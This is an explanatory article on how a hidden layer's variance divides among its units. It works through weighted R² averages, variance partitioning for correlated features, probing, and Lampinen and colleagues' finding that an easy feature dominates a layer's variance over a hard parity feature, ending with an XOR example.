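# How much of a hidden layer's variance each unit carries, and what that says about features

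## How a layer's variance divides among its units

Artificial neural networks compute in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and turns it into a new list. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Each number in a layer's new list comes from one unit, also called a neuron. A typical unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight learned in training, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is the rectifier, which keeps positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The result is the unit's activation on that input. In a language model, which reads text as a sequence of short pieces called tokens, a unit has one activation for every token.

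A unit's variance is the average squared distance of its activation from its mean, so it measures how much the activation changes from input to input. If a unit in an image classifier has a high activation on pictures of dogs and a low one on everything else, knowing whether a picture shows a dog predicts most of that change. Researchers then say that this property explains most of the unit's variance. They also measure how much of a whole layer's variance a property explains. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Representation biases* that many standard analyses treat the variance a signal carries as a proxy for its importance, an assumption that their own experiments call into question.

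The property being tracked is a feature, a word with several meanings in this field. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that researchers have used it for individual neurons, directions and parts of circuits. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) use it for a geometric structure inside the network that predicts a concept and influences the related behaviour. The arithmetic of variance is easier to follow if the property of the input and its trace in the network have separate names. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) separate the two by defining a feature as a property that can be written as a function of the input, such as "exactly one of the first and third bits is 1". One can then measure whether any unit follows that property.

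A direction is a weighted sum of a layer's units, such as twice the first unit plus the third. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) count both neurons and directions as units, since each is a single number computed from the input. Here, a unit is always one neuron.

### The layer as a weighted average of its units

Take a layer of n units with activations h₁, h₂, …, hₙ. Each input puts the layer at one point in an n-dimensional space, and the layer's total variance V is the mean squared distance of those points from their average. By Pythagoras's theorem a squared distance is the sum of the squared differences along the axes, so

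V = Var(h₁) + Var(h₂) + … + Var(hₙ).

A layer's covariance matrix has the units' variances on its diagonal and their covariances off it. V is the sum of the diagonal, called the trace. The covariances don't enter this sum, so two units with identical activations each count in full. A unit's variance share is its variance divided by V, wᵢ = Var(hᵢ)/V, and the shares add up to 1. Rotating the axes would change the shares but not the total.

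To find out how much of this a feature explains, one fits a linear regression from the feature's value to each unit's activation. Write Sᵢ for the mean squared error that remains in unit i. The unit's variance explained is

R²ᵢ = 1 − Sᵢ/Var(hᵢ),

which is 1 if the feature predicts the unit exactly and 0 if it predicts no better than the unit's mean. For the layer, one adds up the errors and divides by the total variance:

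R²(layer) = 1 − (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ)/V.

In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues use this pooled form for regressions onto a whole layer. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (2026) writes it as a ratio of traces. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann also divide by the summed variance of the units.

The two definitions fit together in one step. The definition of R²ᵢ gives Sᵢ = Var(hᵢ)(1 − R²ᵢ). Substituting this into the formula for the layer leaves

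R²(layer) = w₁R²₁ + w₂R²₂ + … + wₙR²ₙ.

The layer's R² is therefore the average of the units' R² values, weighted by each unit's share of the variance. This holds however the predictions were made, so it also applies to predictions from several features at once and to data not used in the fit.

An unweighted average gives the expected R² of a unit picked at random, however little that unit varies. It is easy to confuse with the variance-weighted average because software may apply one of them by default. For example, *sklearn.metrics.r2_score*, a function in the widely used Python library scikit-learn, weights all outputs equally by default and offers weighting by variance as an option.

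### Three units and two features

A small layer shows how far apart the two averages can be. Let E and H be two features of the input, each equal to +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half, and independent of one another. Each has mean 0 and variance 1. The layer has three units:

h₁ = 3E, h₂ = 2E + H, h₃ = H.

E and H are independent, so the variance of a sum of their multiples is the sum of the squared coefficients. The units' variances are 9, 5 and 1, and the layer's total is 15.

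| Unit | Variance | Share | Raw variance from E | Raw variance from H | R² for E | R² for H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ = 3E | 9 | 9/15 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| h₂ = 2E + H | 5 | 5/15 | 4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| h₃ = H | 1 | 1/15 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Layer | 15 | 1 | 13 | 2 | 13/15 | 2/15 |

E explains 13/15 of the layer's variance, about 87%, and H explains 2/15, about 13%. The identity gives the same result for E: (9/15)(1) + (5/15)(0.8) + (1/15)(0) = 13/15. The unweighted averages are 0.6 for E and 0.4 for H. Both calculations are correct, but E's figure is 6.5 times H's when units are weighted by variance and 1.5 times H's when they are not.

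A fourth unit, h₄ = 0.01H, would have a variance of 0.0001, less than a hundred-thousandth of the total, so adding it would leave the layer's R² values unchanged to four decimal places. But the new unit has an R² of 1 for H and 0 for E, so the unweighted average would rise to 0.55 for H and fall to 0.45 for E, putting H ahead. The unweighted average may be a fair measure of how many units follow a feature, but it gives almost no information about the layer's variance.

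The table also separates raw from normalised values. Raw explained variance is in squared activation units and can be added across units. A normalised value, R², is a fraction of one unit's own variance and can be averaged across units only with the right weights. H explains a raw variance of 1 in both h₂ and h₃, although its R² is 0.2 in one and 1 in the other. Multiplying a unit's activation by a constant changes its raw explained variance but not its R², so neither scale suits every purpose. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann plot raw values to make the units of a layer easier to compare. In their curves over the course of training, they divide the value at every time point by the layer's variance at the end of training, so that the curves show growth in a feature's variance.

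Most people who inspected h₂ would call it an E unit, since E explains four fifths of its variance. Yet h₂ also holds half of the raw variance that H has in the layer. Neuroscientists use the term mixed selectivity for units like h₂ that depend on several features at once. Assigning all of each unit's variance to its leading feature would credit E with h₁ and h₂, 14/15 of the layer's variance, and H with h₃ alone, 1/15. H's true share is 2/15. The error can be much larger in a layer where most units are mixed, and a feature that leads in no unit would be credited with no variance.

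### Variance that belongs to a combination

In the three-unit layer, each activation is the sum of a part due to E and a part due to H. Hidden units are usually nonlinear, however, so some of their variance may come from an interaction between features. Analysis of variance is the standard way to separate out that part. *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) traces the method to Fisher and Mackenzie's 1923 work on experiments with a few categorical factors.

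The procedure writes the unit's activation as a sum of four terms. The first is the overall mean. The second is the main effect of E, which is the average activation at each value of E minus the overall mean. The third is the main effect of H, computed the same way. The fourth is the interaction, which is whatever remains after subtracting the other three from the activation. When the features are independent, these terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up exactly to the unit's variance.

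Consider a rectified unit, h = max(0, E + H). It is 2 when both features are +1, and 0 in the other three cases. With four equally likely cases its mean is 0.5, its mean square is 1, and its variance is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Where E = +1 the unit averages 1, and where E = −1 it averages 0, so the main effect of E is 0.5E. The main effect of H is 0.5H. Subtracting the mean and both main effects leaves 0.5EH, and the whole unit is

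max(0, E + H) = 0.5 + 0.5E + 0.5H + 0.5EH.

The last three terms each have variance 0.25, so E, H and their product EH each account for a third of the unit's variance. EH is +1 when the two features agree and −1 when they differ, so it is a feature in its own right. A linear regression on E and H alone reaches an R² of only 2/3, even though the two features completely determine the unit's value. Someone who saw that R² might attribute the missing third to noise or an unknown third feature. Adding EH as a predictor brings R² to 1.

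*On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (Owen and Prieur, 2016) describes three ways to measure how much of the unit's variance is due to E. Two are Sobol' indices. The first counts only the variance that E explains alone, which is 1/3 here, and the second counts every term that includes E, which is 2/3. The third is the Shapley value, a rule from economics for dividing a team's output among its members. It splits each interaction equally among the features involved, so E gets 1/3 plus half of the other 1/3, or 1/2, and H gets the same. For independent features, the Shapley value always lies between the two Sobol' indices, or equals both when there is no interaction.

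### Features that go together

All of this relied on E and H being independent. In ordinary data, features are often correlated. For example, pictures with grass have more cows in them. If a unit's activation rises with the amount of grass, a regression on cows will explain some of its variance.

Let h = E + H, with E and H balanced as before but correlated at 0.5, so that they agree on three quarters of the inputs. The variance of h is now 1 + 1 + 2(0.5) = 3. The covariance of h with E is 1.5, so the R² from E alone is 1.5²/3 = 0.75. By symmetry, the R² from H alone is also 0.75. The two R² values sum to 1.5, which is more than 1 because both regressions count the variance that E and H share. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann warn that their measure could count the same variance twice, and they built their datasets with independent features to prevent this.

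The usual analysis of variance does not help either, as Owen and Prieur show for a sum of two correlated variables. With the present numbers, their formulas give main effects of 1.5E and 1.5H and an "interaction" of −0.5E − 0.5H, even though the unit has no interaction. The mean squares of these terms are 2.25, 2.25 and 0.75, which add up to 5.25, while the unit's variance is only 3.

Brain researchers faced this problem earlier because they often predict recorded brain activity from correlated properties of films or speech. Their usual remedy, variance partitioning, compares a joint regression with regressions that leave one feature out. In the formulation of *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance*, the variance unique to E is the R² of the joint model minus the R² of H alone, and the shared variance is the sum of the two separate R² values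 minus the joint R². Here the joint model has an R² of 1 and each feature alone has an R² of 0.75, so each unique part is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 and the shared part is 0.75 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.5. For any correlation ρ between 0 and 1, each feature alone explains (1 + ρ)/2 of the same unit's variance, the shared part is ρ, and each unique part is (1 − ρ)/2, which shrinks towards zero as the features become more correlated.

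A Shapley split divides the shared part between the features by averaging what each one adds to R² over the orders in which they can enter the regression. E adds 0.75 if it enters first and 0.25 if it enters second, so it gets 0.5, and H gets 0.5 too. The regression literature calls this method LMG, after Lindeman and two co-authors. *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* sets two conditions for a proper decomposition of variance: the parts must sum to the R² of the joint model, and when the features are uncorrelated, each part must equal the R² of that feature alone. The Shapley split of a regression's R² meets both. The R² values of the separate features don't meet the first condition, and neither do the unique parts without the shared part.

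Shapley shares add up to the total explained variance, but Owen and Prieur show that they can give a variable credit for an output that does not depend on it. For a unit equal to E alone, a feature H with correlation ρ to E gets ρ²/2, or 0.125 when ρ is 0.5. The unique part of H in that unit is 0, which is the better measure of whether H adds anything. The shared part can be negative. For h = E − H with the same correlation of 0.5, the variance is 1, each feature alone explains 0.25, and both together explain all of it, so the shared part is 0.25 + 0.25 − 1 = −0.5. This value is not a literal amount of variance. It is negative because each feature predicts h better once the other is in the regression to cancel what they have in common.

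Variance partitioning also takes a lot of computation, because it yields 2ᵐ − 1 pieces for m groups of features and needs one regression for each combination of groups. The examples in *Feature-space selection with banded ridge regression* use up to 22 groups, which would require more than four million regressions. The paper instead uses the product measure, which in its basic form multiplies each feature's standardised regression weight by its correlation with the response. This needs only one regression, and for h = E + H it also gives 0.5 each. It too can be negative, when a feature has a positive weight in the joint model but a negative correlation with the response.

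The same paper describes a case where the choice changed a conclusion. Researchers predicted brain scans recorded during a visual task from two sets of features. One set described low-level motion in the scene, and the other described its objects and actions. Used alone, the object and action features predicted activity significantly even in low-level visual areas, which seemed to suggest that those areas represented meaning. In a joint regression with a separate penalty for each set, these features no longer predicted activity in the low-level areas. They had appeared to predict it only because they were correlated with the motion features.

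None of these splits shows which of two correlated features a network computed. In simple cases like h = E + H, the unique part is a low estimate of a feature's contribution, and the R² of the feature alone is a high one. When the two estimates are far apart, the data are not enough to determine the contribution, and going further requires new inputs in which the features vary independently, or a direct intervention on the network. Unique parts, shared parts and Shapley values are sums and differences of R² values, so the weighted-average identity still holds for each of them. The layer's value is the average of the units' values, weighted by variance share.

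### Predicting units and predicting features

Every regression so far has predicted the units' activations from the feature, which neuroscientists call an encoding model. Predicting the feature from the activations instead is called decoding. *Decoding and encoding models reveal the role of mental simulation* does both on one set of brain scans. In research on neural networks, the decoder is usually a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a feature from a layer's activations. Barez and colleagues describe probes as among the most widely used tools in the field.

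With one unit and one feature, linearly regressing the unit on the feature gives the same R² as regressing the feature on the unit, because both equal the squared correlation. For h₂ and H in the three-unit layer, that value is 0.2. With a whole layer, the two directions can give different results. H explains 2/15 of the layer's variance, yet a probe can recover H exactly from h₃. Even without h₃, a probe can recover H exactly as h₂ − (2/3)h₁, because the subtraction cancels E. The encoding R² averages over all the units, weighted by their variance, while a decoder can use whichever combination of units recovers the feature and ignore the rest.

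A probe's success also depends on the kind of function it uses. The unit h₂ takes four values, 3, 1, −1 and −3, one for each combination of E and H, so a lookup table could read both features off h₂ alone. A linear regression of H on h₂ stays at 0.2.

High decoding accuracy is weak evidence that training put a feature into a layer. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann decoded a simple feature, the value of an input bit, with at least 98% accuracy from the penultimate layer of an untrained network, because the random weights had preserved the information. A low R² from feature to layer is also weak evidence that a feature is missing, as H in the three-unit layer shows. Neither regression shows that later layers use the feature. Barez and colleagues stress that testing this requires intervening on the activations and observing the effect on the output.

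### Negative values and near-silent units

An ordinary regression with an intercept cannot have an R² below 0 on the data used to fit it, because a slope of zero, which predicts the mean, already gives an R² of 0. Researchers prefer to score the regression on fresh data, because a fitted line also follows noise in the sample. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann fit on one set of inputs and score on another. On the new inputs, the error can exceed the unit's variance, which makes R² negative. An example in the scikit-learn documentation has true values of 1, 2 and 3 and predictions of 3, 2 and 1. The squared errors sum to 8 and the squared distances from the mean sum to 2, so R² is 1 − 8/2 = −3. If a feature is unrelated to a unit, the fitted slope is pure sampling noise, and the held-out R² is slightly negative on average.

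The choice of baseline also varies. The scikit-learn score compares the prediction with the mean of the data being scored. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains can emerge* compares it with the mean of the training data, so a negative value means that the feature predicted worse than a constant learned from the same training data.

Some researchers replace negative values with 0. *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance* does so on the grounds that negative variance has no interpretation. When there are many units, this removes chance errors below zero but keeps those above, so a feature that no unit carries can end up with a positive average. It also breaks the weighted-average identity, which holds only if the negative values are kept. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains can emerge* averages within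 each participant before replacing negative values, so that errors can cancel.

The most extreme R² values come from units whose output barely varies, because R² divides by the unit's variance and even a small error is large relative to a variance near zero. Suppose a rectified unit outputs 0 on all but one of 1,000 inputs, where it reaches 10, and that this input has H = +1. Half of the inputs have H = +1, so the regression predicts 10/500 = 0.02 for all of those and 0 for the others. On a second set of 1,000 inputs, the unit again fires once, this time at 0.1, on another input with H = +1. The regression's errors are small, but the unit's variance is even smaller, so R² comes to about −19.6. Before dividing by the unit's variance, the variance explained by the feature is only −0.0002. Adding this unit to the three-unit layer lowers the unweighted average for H from 0.4 to about −4.6 but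 barely changes the weighted average.

A unit that never fires in either set has no defined R², because the formula divides zero by zero. By default, the scikit-learn function replaces the result with 1.0 if the prediction is perfect and 0.0 if it is not. A regression fitted to a column of zeros predicts zero, which is perfect, so a dead unit scores 1.0 for every feature. Adding one such unit to the three-unit layer would raise the unweighted averages to 0.7 for E and 0.55 for H, a sum of 1.25 for two independent features. Variance weighting gives the unit zero weight, so it does not affect the average.

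Brain researchers guard against a similar problem with a threshold. *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, a tutorial on predicting brain scans, recommends first measuring how much of the response at each location repeats when the same stimulus returns, since no model can predict the rest. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* partitions variance only at locations where at least 5% of it is explainable in this sense. A network run without deliberate randomness always gives the same activation for the same input, so all of its variance is repeatable. A quiet unit is unreliable instead because there are too few informative inputs to fit it on. Still, *SVCCA* (2017), a paper on comparing the layers of different networks, reports that many low-variance directions are mostly noise, and keeps only as many directions as it needs to account for 99% of the variance. Such a cut-off makes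 normalised values more stable, but it can also discard a faint feature that the network relies on, so the raw variance of every unit should appear next to the R² values.

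## A network that learns one easy and one hard feature, unit by unit

The three-unit layer is an invented example. In 2024 Lampinen and colleagues found the same kind of imbalance in networks that had learned to report an easy and a hard feature without error. For one of these networks, they calculated how much variance each feature explained in every unit of the last hidden layer, at stages from the start to the end of training. Their plots show which units carried the hard feature and what else those units carried.

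### The task and the network

The network was a multilayer perceptron, in which every unit receives the activations of all the units in the layer before it. Its four hidden layers had 256, 128, 64 and 64 units. Each hidden unit used a leaky rectifier, which multiplies negative sums by 0.01 instead of replacing them with zero. The last hidden layer, known as the penultimate layer, fed two outputs, one for each feature. Each output was a weighted sum of the 64 activations plus a constant, and its sign determined the network's answer, 0 or 1.

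The input was a list of random bits. The easy feature was the value of one bit, A. The hard feature was the sum of four other bits modulo 2:

easy = A, hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2.

The hard feature is therefore 1 when an odd number of the four bits are 1. The remaining bits are noise that the network has to learn to ignore. Lampinen and colleagues give the input length as 32 bits in their main text and 64 in the appendix. They also describe the easy feature as a single bit in the main text, but as four identical copies of a bit in the appendix, to match the number of bits that determine the hard feature. When they compared the two versions, using copies slightly widened the gap between the features but didn't change the overall pattern.

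A sum modulo 2, or parity, is hard to learn because knowing three of the four bits doesn't help predict it. The last bit can still make it 0 or 1. A linear regression of the hard feature on all the input bits has an R² of 0, while A alone predicts the easy feature perfectly. The hard feature also takes more data and more updates to learn, and the smallest network that can compute it is deeper and wider.

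The training set had 4,096 examples, and every weight update used all of them. Even with 32-bit inputs, that is less than a millionth of the possible inputs, so a network could not do well on new inputs by memorising examples. The trained networks still classified both features perfectly on held-out inputs. The loss, the measure of error that training reduces, approached zero for both.

The two features were independent, and each was 1 on half of the inputs. Each had its own output, computed from just a weighted sum of the penultimate units. Nobody could therefore have predicted from the network's behaviour alone that one feature would take up far more of the penultimate layer than the other.

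### Over 50% against about 5%

To measure a feature's strength, Lampinen and colleagues regressed the 64 activations on the feature's value. In words, they describe the pooled R² defined earlier, but the formula they print is slightly different:

R² = average over inputs x of [1 − ‖W f(x) − φ(x)‖² / ‖φ(x)‖²].

Here f(x) is the feature's value, φ(x) is the list of activations with the mean subtracted, and W is the list of fitted weights. The formula computes one ratio for each input and then averages the ratios.

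The printed formula can give a very different number from the pooled R². Take the unit h₂ = 2E + H from the three-unit layer. Predicting h₂ from E leaves a squared error of 1 on every input, while h₂² is 9 on half of the inputs and 1 on the other half. The pooled R² is 1 − 1/5 = 0.8. The average of the ratios is (1/9 + 1)/2 = 5/9, so the printed formula gives 4/9, or about 0.44. For H, the pooled R² is 0.2 and the printed formula gives about −1.22. Inputs on which the layer is close to its mean have tiny denominators, so they dominate the average in the printed formula. The weighted-average identity also fails for that formula. The accompanying text defines the total variance as the variance of the units across all inputs, so the formula is probably a notation error, and the published percentages are best read as pooled R² values.

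Lampinen and colleagues (2025) report that the easy feature accounts for over 50% of the penultimate layer's variance and the hard one for around 5%. The gap arises partly because the network learns the easy feature earlier and partly because a parity can be encoded in many different ways.

The averages over ten training runs also show when the gap opened. The network learned the easy feature to high accuracy almost at once, but the variance explained by that feature kept growing long after that. It grew fastest while the network was improving most rapidly on the hard feature. Learning the hard feature made the easy one more dominant instead of taking variance away from it. Lampinen and colleagues suspect some cooperative pressure between the two.

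Dividing by the layer's final variance makes the early values in these curves look small, so the paper also plots each feature's share of the layer's variance at that point in training. On that scale, the easy feature was ahead of the hard one even in the untrained network, and the later pattern was much the same.

### The 64 units of one run

A tenfold gap across the whole layer could come from several arrangements of units. For example, the layer could have ten easy-feature units for every hard-feature unit, all equally active. It could have equal numbers of both, with the easy ones much more active. Or single units could carry both features in unequal amounts. To find out which, Lampinen and colleagues measured four quantities in each unit of one trained network's penultimate layer, all as raw explained variance.

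The four quantities were the variance explained by the easy feature, by the hard feature, by all 16 combinations of W, X, Y and Z (with a separate predictor for each), and by the other inputs. The regression on the 16 combinations detects units that help to compute the parity without correlating with it. For example, a unit that adds up the four bits would be a natural step towards the answer, but its R² for the parity is 0.

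They show these values at seven points in training. For each point, the last column of the table gives the highest mark on the variance axis, which roughly indicates the largest value in any unit.

| Stage | Training step | Highest mark on the axis |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0 | 0.003 |
| Easy feature at 95% test accuracy | 500 | 0.01 |
| Easy feature at 100% | 1,000 | 0.06 |
| Hard feature begins to improve | 27,000 | 2 |
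| Hard feature at 95% | 42,250 | 20 |
| Hard feature at 100% | 43,500 | 30 |
| End of training | 69,000 | 50 |

The scale grew about thirtyfold between when the network mastered the easy feature and when it first made progress on the hard one, then about another tenfold while it learned the hard one. The network's activations were therefore still changing substantially after it could answer every easy question correctly.

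The units that ended up with the most hard-feature variance were those that had carried the most easy-feature variance early on. As they picked up the hard feature, their easy-feature variance also grew, so most of them still carried more of the easy feature at the end. Only some of the units that carried the easy feature early on acquired a signal about the hard one.

Some made-up numbers show what this does to a unit's R². Suppose a unit starts as h = E and ends as h = 4E + H, with E and H each equal to ±1 as before. Its raw variance from H has risen from 0 to 1, which may be enough for the outputs to use. But its variance from E has risen from 1 to 16, so H explains only 1/17 of the unit's variance, about 6%. After training, the unit will look like an easy-feature unit with a little noise.

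A few units developed differently. At the start they carried at least as much signal about the four hard inputs as about the easy one, and they became somewhat more selective for the hard inputs as the network learned the harder task. Even these are not necessarily parity units, because a unit that responds to single bits or to particular combinations of them also counts as selective for the hard inputs.

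Many units also carried a noticeable signal about inputs that neither output needed, or about nonlinear patterns of the relevant inputs. This signal grew along with the features. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that some of the irrelevant inputs may have been weakly correlated with a feature by chance, or that the signal may be a by-product of how the network learns. Chance correlations are certain to occur. With 4,096 random examples, the correlation between two unrelated bits has a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016, and with dozens of noise bits a few will be two or more standard deviations from zero.

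The result also fits what Lampinen and colleagues described in 2025. They report that more units encode the easy feature, and that even units with information about the hard feature tend to have more of their variance explained by the easy one, especially the most active units. Those units also count most towards the 50% and the 5%, because the layer's R² weights each unit by its variance.

### How much one run can show

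The unit-by-unit account comes from a single training run, while averages over ten runs support the layer's percentages. The single run's timing may not have been typical. It reached 95% accuracy on the hard feature only at step 42,250, while the averaged curves reach perfect accuracy on both features before step 40,000.

Repeating the analysis across training runs is harder for individual units than for a whole layer. Each network starts from random weights, so the fortieth unit in one network does not correspond to the fortieth unit in another, and averaging the two would be meaningless. One could instead calculate, within each run, the correlation across units between early easy-feature variance and final hard-feature variance, then compare the correlations between runs. Lampinen and colleagues describe the pattern from their plots and do not report such a statistic.

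Part of the pattern also has a simpler explanation, which is that raw variance depends on a unit's overall scale. Units with a large scale from early in training would tend to carry more easy-feature variance at first and more hard-feature variance later, even if the network had no particular tendency to represent the hard feature in easy-feature units.

Judging by the axes of each unit's plot, about a dozen of the 64 units never reached an explained variance of 0.01 for any of the four quantities, while the most active units reached 10 or more. The leaky rectifier may explain why the low-variance units had any variance at all. If a unit's incoming sum is always negative, its activation is 0.01 times that sum, so its variance is a ten-thousandth of what it would be on the positive side. Because these units have little variance both early and late, including them strengthens any correlation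 between early and late variance.

Comparing the two features within a unit avoids this weakness, because rescaling the unit multiplies both features' variances by the same factor. The easy feature usually explains more of a unit's variance than the hard one, even in units that carry the hard one, and this finding is therefore more reliable than the claim about where the hard feature settles.

### A score for sparsity

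Lampinen and colleagues also tested, over ten runs, whether fewer units represent hard features than easy ones. They rescaled every unit to a variance of 1, then decoded each feature with a logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no feature from a weighted sum of the units' activations. If the decoder uses mainly a handful of units, a few of its coefficients will be much larger than the others.

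The score turns the coefficients β₁, …, βₙ into positive numbers that add up to 1,

pᵢ = exp|βᵢ| / (exp|β₁| + … + exp|βₙ|),

and calculates their entropy, −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₙ log pₙ). Entropy is a measure of spread. It has its maximum, log n, when all the coefficients are the same size, and it approaches 0 when one coefficient is far larger than the rest. The sparsity score is

(log n − entropy) / log n,

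which is 0 for a perfectly even spread and approaches 1 for a single dominant unit.

Lampinen and colleagues applied the sparsity score to six hard features, ranging from a simple AND of four bits to parity. The more complex features tended to have higher scores, which means sparser representations. The difference remained when the network learned the hard feature before it saw the easy one. This agrees with the single run, where only some units gained hard-feature variance. The researchers think this selective gain probably contributes to the difference in sparsity.

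However, the score depends on the size of the coefficients as well as on how they are distributed. A decoder for 64 units that gives all but one a coefficient of zero is as sparse as possible, but its score is about 0.004 if the remaining coefficient is 1 and about 0.56 if it is 5. A decoder needs larger coefficients when a feature accounts for only a small part of each unit's variance, because it has to amplify a weak signal. Some of the higher score for hard features may therefore reflect their low variance rather than a smaller number of units. Dividing the absolute coefficients by their sum, instead of taking exponentials, would remove the dependence on size.

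### Directions that separate the features

In the run that Lampinen and colleagues examined, most units that carried the hard feature carried more of the easy feature than of the hard one, so changing such a unit's activation would disturb both. They showed that, in one of their trained networks, directions across the whole layer can separate the two features much better than single units can.

They started from the regressions, which predict one pattern of activations when a two-valued feature is present and another when it is absent. With a fitted intercept, these patterns are the average activations in the two cases. They subtracted one average from the other to get a difference vector with one number for each of the 64 units. For every test input, they then shifted the activations by positive and negative multiples of this vector and recorded the network's answers.

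Moving the activations along the easy feature's vector flipped the easy answer on every input and changed none of the hard answers. Moving them along the hard feature's vector flipped all the hard answers and changed the easy ones only when the move was extremely large. The patterns the regressions found are therefore enough to control the outputs.

In the three-unit layer, a direction can correspond to a single feature even when a unit responds to both. Changing E from −1 to +1 changes the activations by (6, 4, 0), and changing H the same way changes them by (0, 2, 2). If the network computes H as h₂ − (2/3)h₁, adding (6, 4, 0) changes this value by 4 − (2/3)(6) = 0, so the answer for H stays the same even though both h₁ and h₂ change. Adding (0, 2, 2) changes it by 2, enough to flip the answer. Fixing h₂ at its mean of 0 would make the value −2E, so the output would track the easy feature,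 with its sign reversed, instead of the hard one.

Smaller changes were enough to flip the hard answers, which follows from the hard feature's smaller explained variance. When a feature takes each of its two values half the time, the average pattern for each value is half the difference vector away from the overall mean. If the vector has length d, the feature explains a raw variance of (d/2)² = d²/4. In the three-unit layer, the squared lengths are 52 and 8, which gives the same raw variances as before, 13 and 2. A tenfold difference in explained variance therefore means the easy feature's vector is √10, or about 3.2, times as long as the hard feature's. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this could also affect how well each feature withstands disturbances.

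The two outputs depend on only two weighted sums of the 64 activations, so any change in the activations that leaves both sums the same leaves both outputs the same. As Lampinen and colleagues observed in 2025, all but two of the layer's dimensions must therefore be irrelevant to the network's behaviour. All 64 units can still matter, because each sum can draw on all of them. The number of units that matter can therefore be very different from the number of dimensions that matter.

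### What the largest directions leave out

Looking at directions instead of single units doesn't help reveal the hard feature if we choose the directions by their variance. Principal component analysis, a standard method of simplifying data, finds the direction along which the layer's activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that covers most of the remaining variance, and so on. When Lampinen and colleagues plotted the activations of one trained network along the first two components, they saw two clusters that matched the two values of the easy feature. The hard feature's values were mixed together within each cluster.

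They then kept only the largest few components of the layer's activations and had the network compute its outputs from those. With two components, it still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until they kept at least four. When they removed the largest components instead, the network retained more of its accuracy on the hard feature than on the easy one.

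One direction is enough to separate the layer's average patterns for a feature's two values, so the easy feature cannot account for all the components that rank ahead of the hard one. Some of the layer's largest components probably carry information that neither output represents, such as the noise inputs or partial combinations of the hard bits. Keeping only the three largest components would preserve this information but lose the hard feature.

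In their plots, the hard feature became visible in the third component, although the network needed four components to be accurate. These findings are compatible because a person looking at a plot can use any pattern that separates the feature's two values, while the network's output weights are fixed and may depend on components that the simplification removed.

The hard feature also moved further down the list when the network had more easy features to learn. t-SNE plots place similar activation patterns close together in two dimensions. They showed the hard feature somewhat better when there was a single easy feature, but with enough easy features it became difficult to see in these plots too.

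### Misfiled and discarded units

Researchers who study single units often group them by what they respond to. In 2025 Lampinen and colleagues warned that units like those in their experiment could be clustered with units that encode only the easy feature, or removed from the analysis because of their mixed selectivity. For example, the invented unit 4E + H has a correlation with E of 4/√17, or about 0.97, so almost any method that groups units by correlation would place it with a pure E unit.

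Discarding mixed units would do more damage. In the single run, the units with the most hard-feature variance mostly carried even more easy-feature variance, so discarding them would lose much of the layer's information about the hard feature. The few units selective for the hard inputs would remain, but they would give a poor idea of how the network represents the parity.

Intervening on the network catches these mistakes only if researchers choose the right targets. Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually choose units or directions that a regression, a clustering or a principal component analysis has already singled out. An experiment on a unit that appears to encode the easy feature would confirm that it affects the easy answer, but the experimenter would discover its other role only by also checking the hard answer. That is simple in a network with two known outputs,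 but nobody has a complete list of the outputs to check in a brain or a large language model.

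## Why the hard feature explains so little variance

In the network that Lampinen and colleagues describe, the hard feature explained only about 5% of the penultimate layer's variance, although the network had learned it perfectly. This is partly because a network can compute a nonlinear feature as the difference between units that mostly vary for other reasons, and two units are enough to show this.

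### XOR from OR and AND

Let X and Y be two independent random bits. Their XOR, or parity, is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. No weighted sum of X and Y equals XOR, so a network needs hidden units to compute it. One unit can compute OR, which is 1 when at least one bit is 1, and another can compute AND, which is 1 when both are.

| X | Y | OR | AND | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
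| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In every row XOR = OR − AND, so an output with weights 1 and −1 computes XOR without error.

OR is 1 in three of the four equally likely rows, so its variance is (3/4)(1/4) = 3/16. AND is 1 in one row and has the same variance. The variance of XOR is (1/2)(1/2) = 1/4. OR and XOR are both 1 in two rows, so their covariance is 1/2 − (3/4)(1/2) = 1/8, and the R² for XOR in the OR unit is

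(1/8)² / (3/16 × 1/4) = (1/64) / (3/64) = 1/3.

AND and XOR are never both 1, so their covariance is 0 − (1/4)(1/2) = −1/8, and the R² is again 1/3. The two units have equal variances, so XOR also explains a third of the layer's variance.

To see where the other two thirds come from, recode the bits as x = 2X − 1 and y = 2Y − 1, which take the values +1 and −1. Then

OR = 3/4 + x/4 + y/4 − xy/4,
AND = 1/4 + x/4 + y/4 + xy/4.

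Each varying term has a variance of 1/16, a third of the unit's total, so the single bits x and y account for two thirds of the layer's variance. The product xy is −1 when XOR is 1 and +1 when XOR is 0, so it carries the same information as XOR. The output subtracts AND from OR, which cancels the x and y terms and leaves 1/2 − xy/2, which is XOR.

A regression can recover this variance if it has a separate predictor for each row of the table. These predictors form a one-hot code, meaning exactly one of them is 1 on any input. Each row fixes the values of both units, so the four predictors together have an R² of 1.

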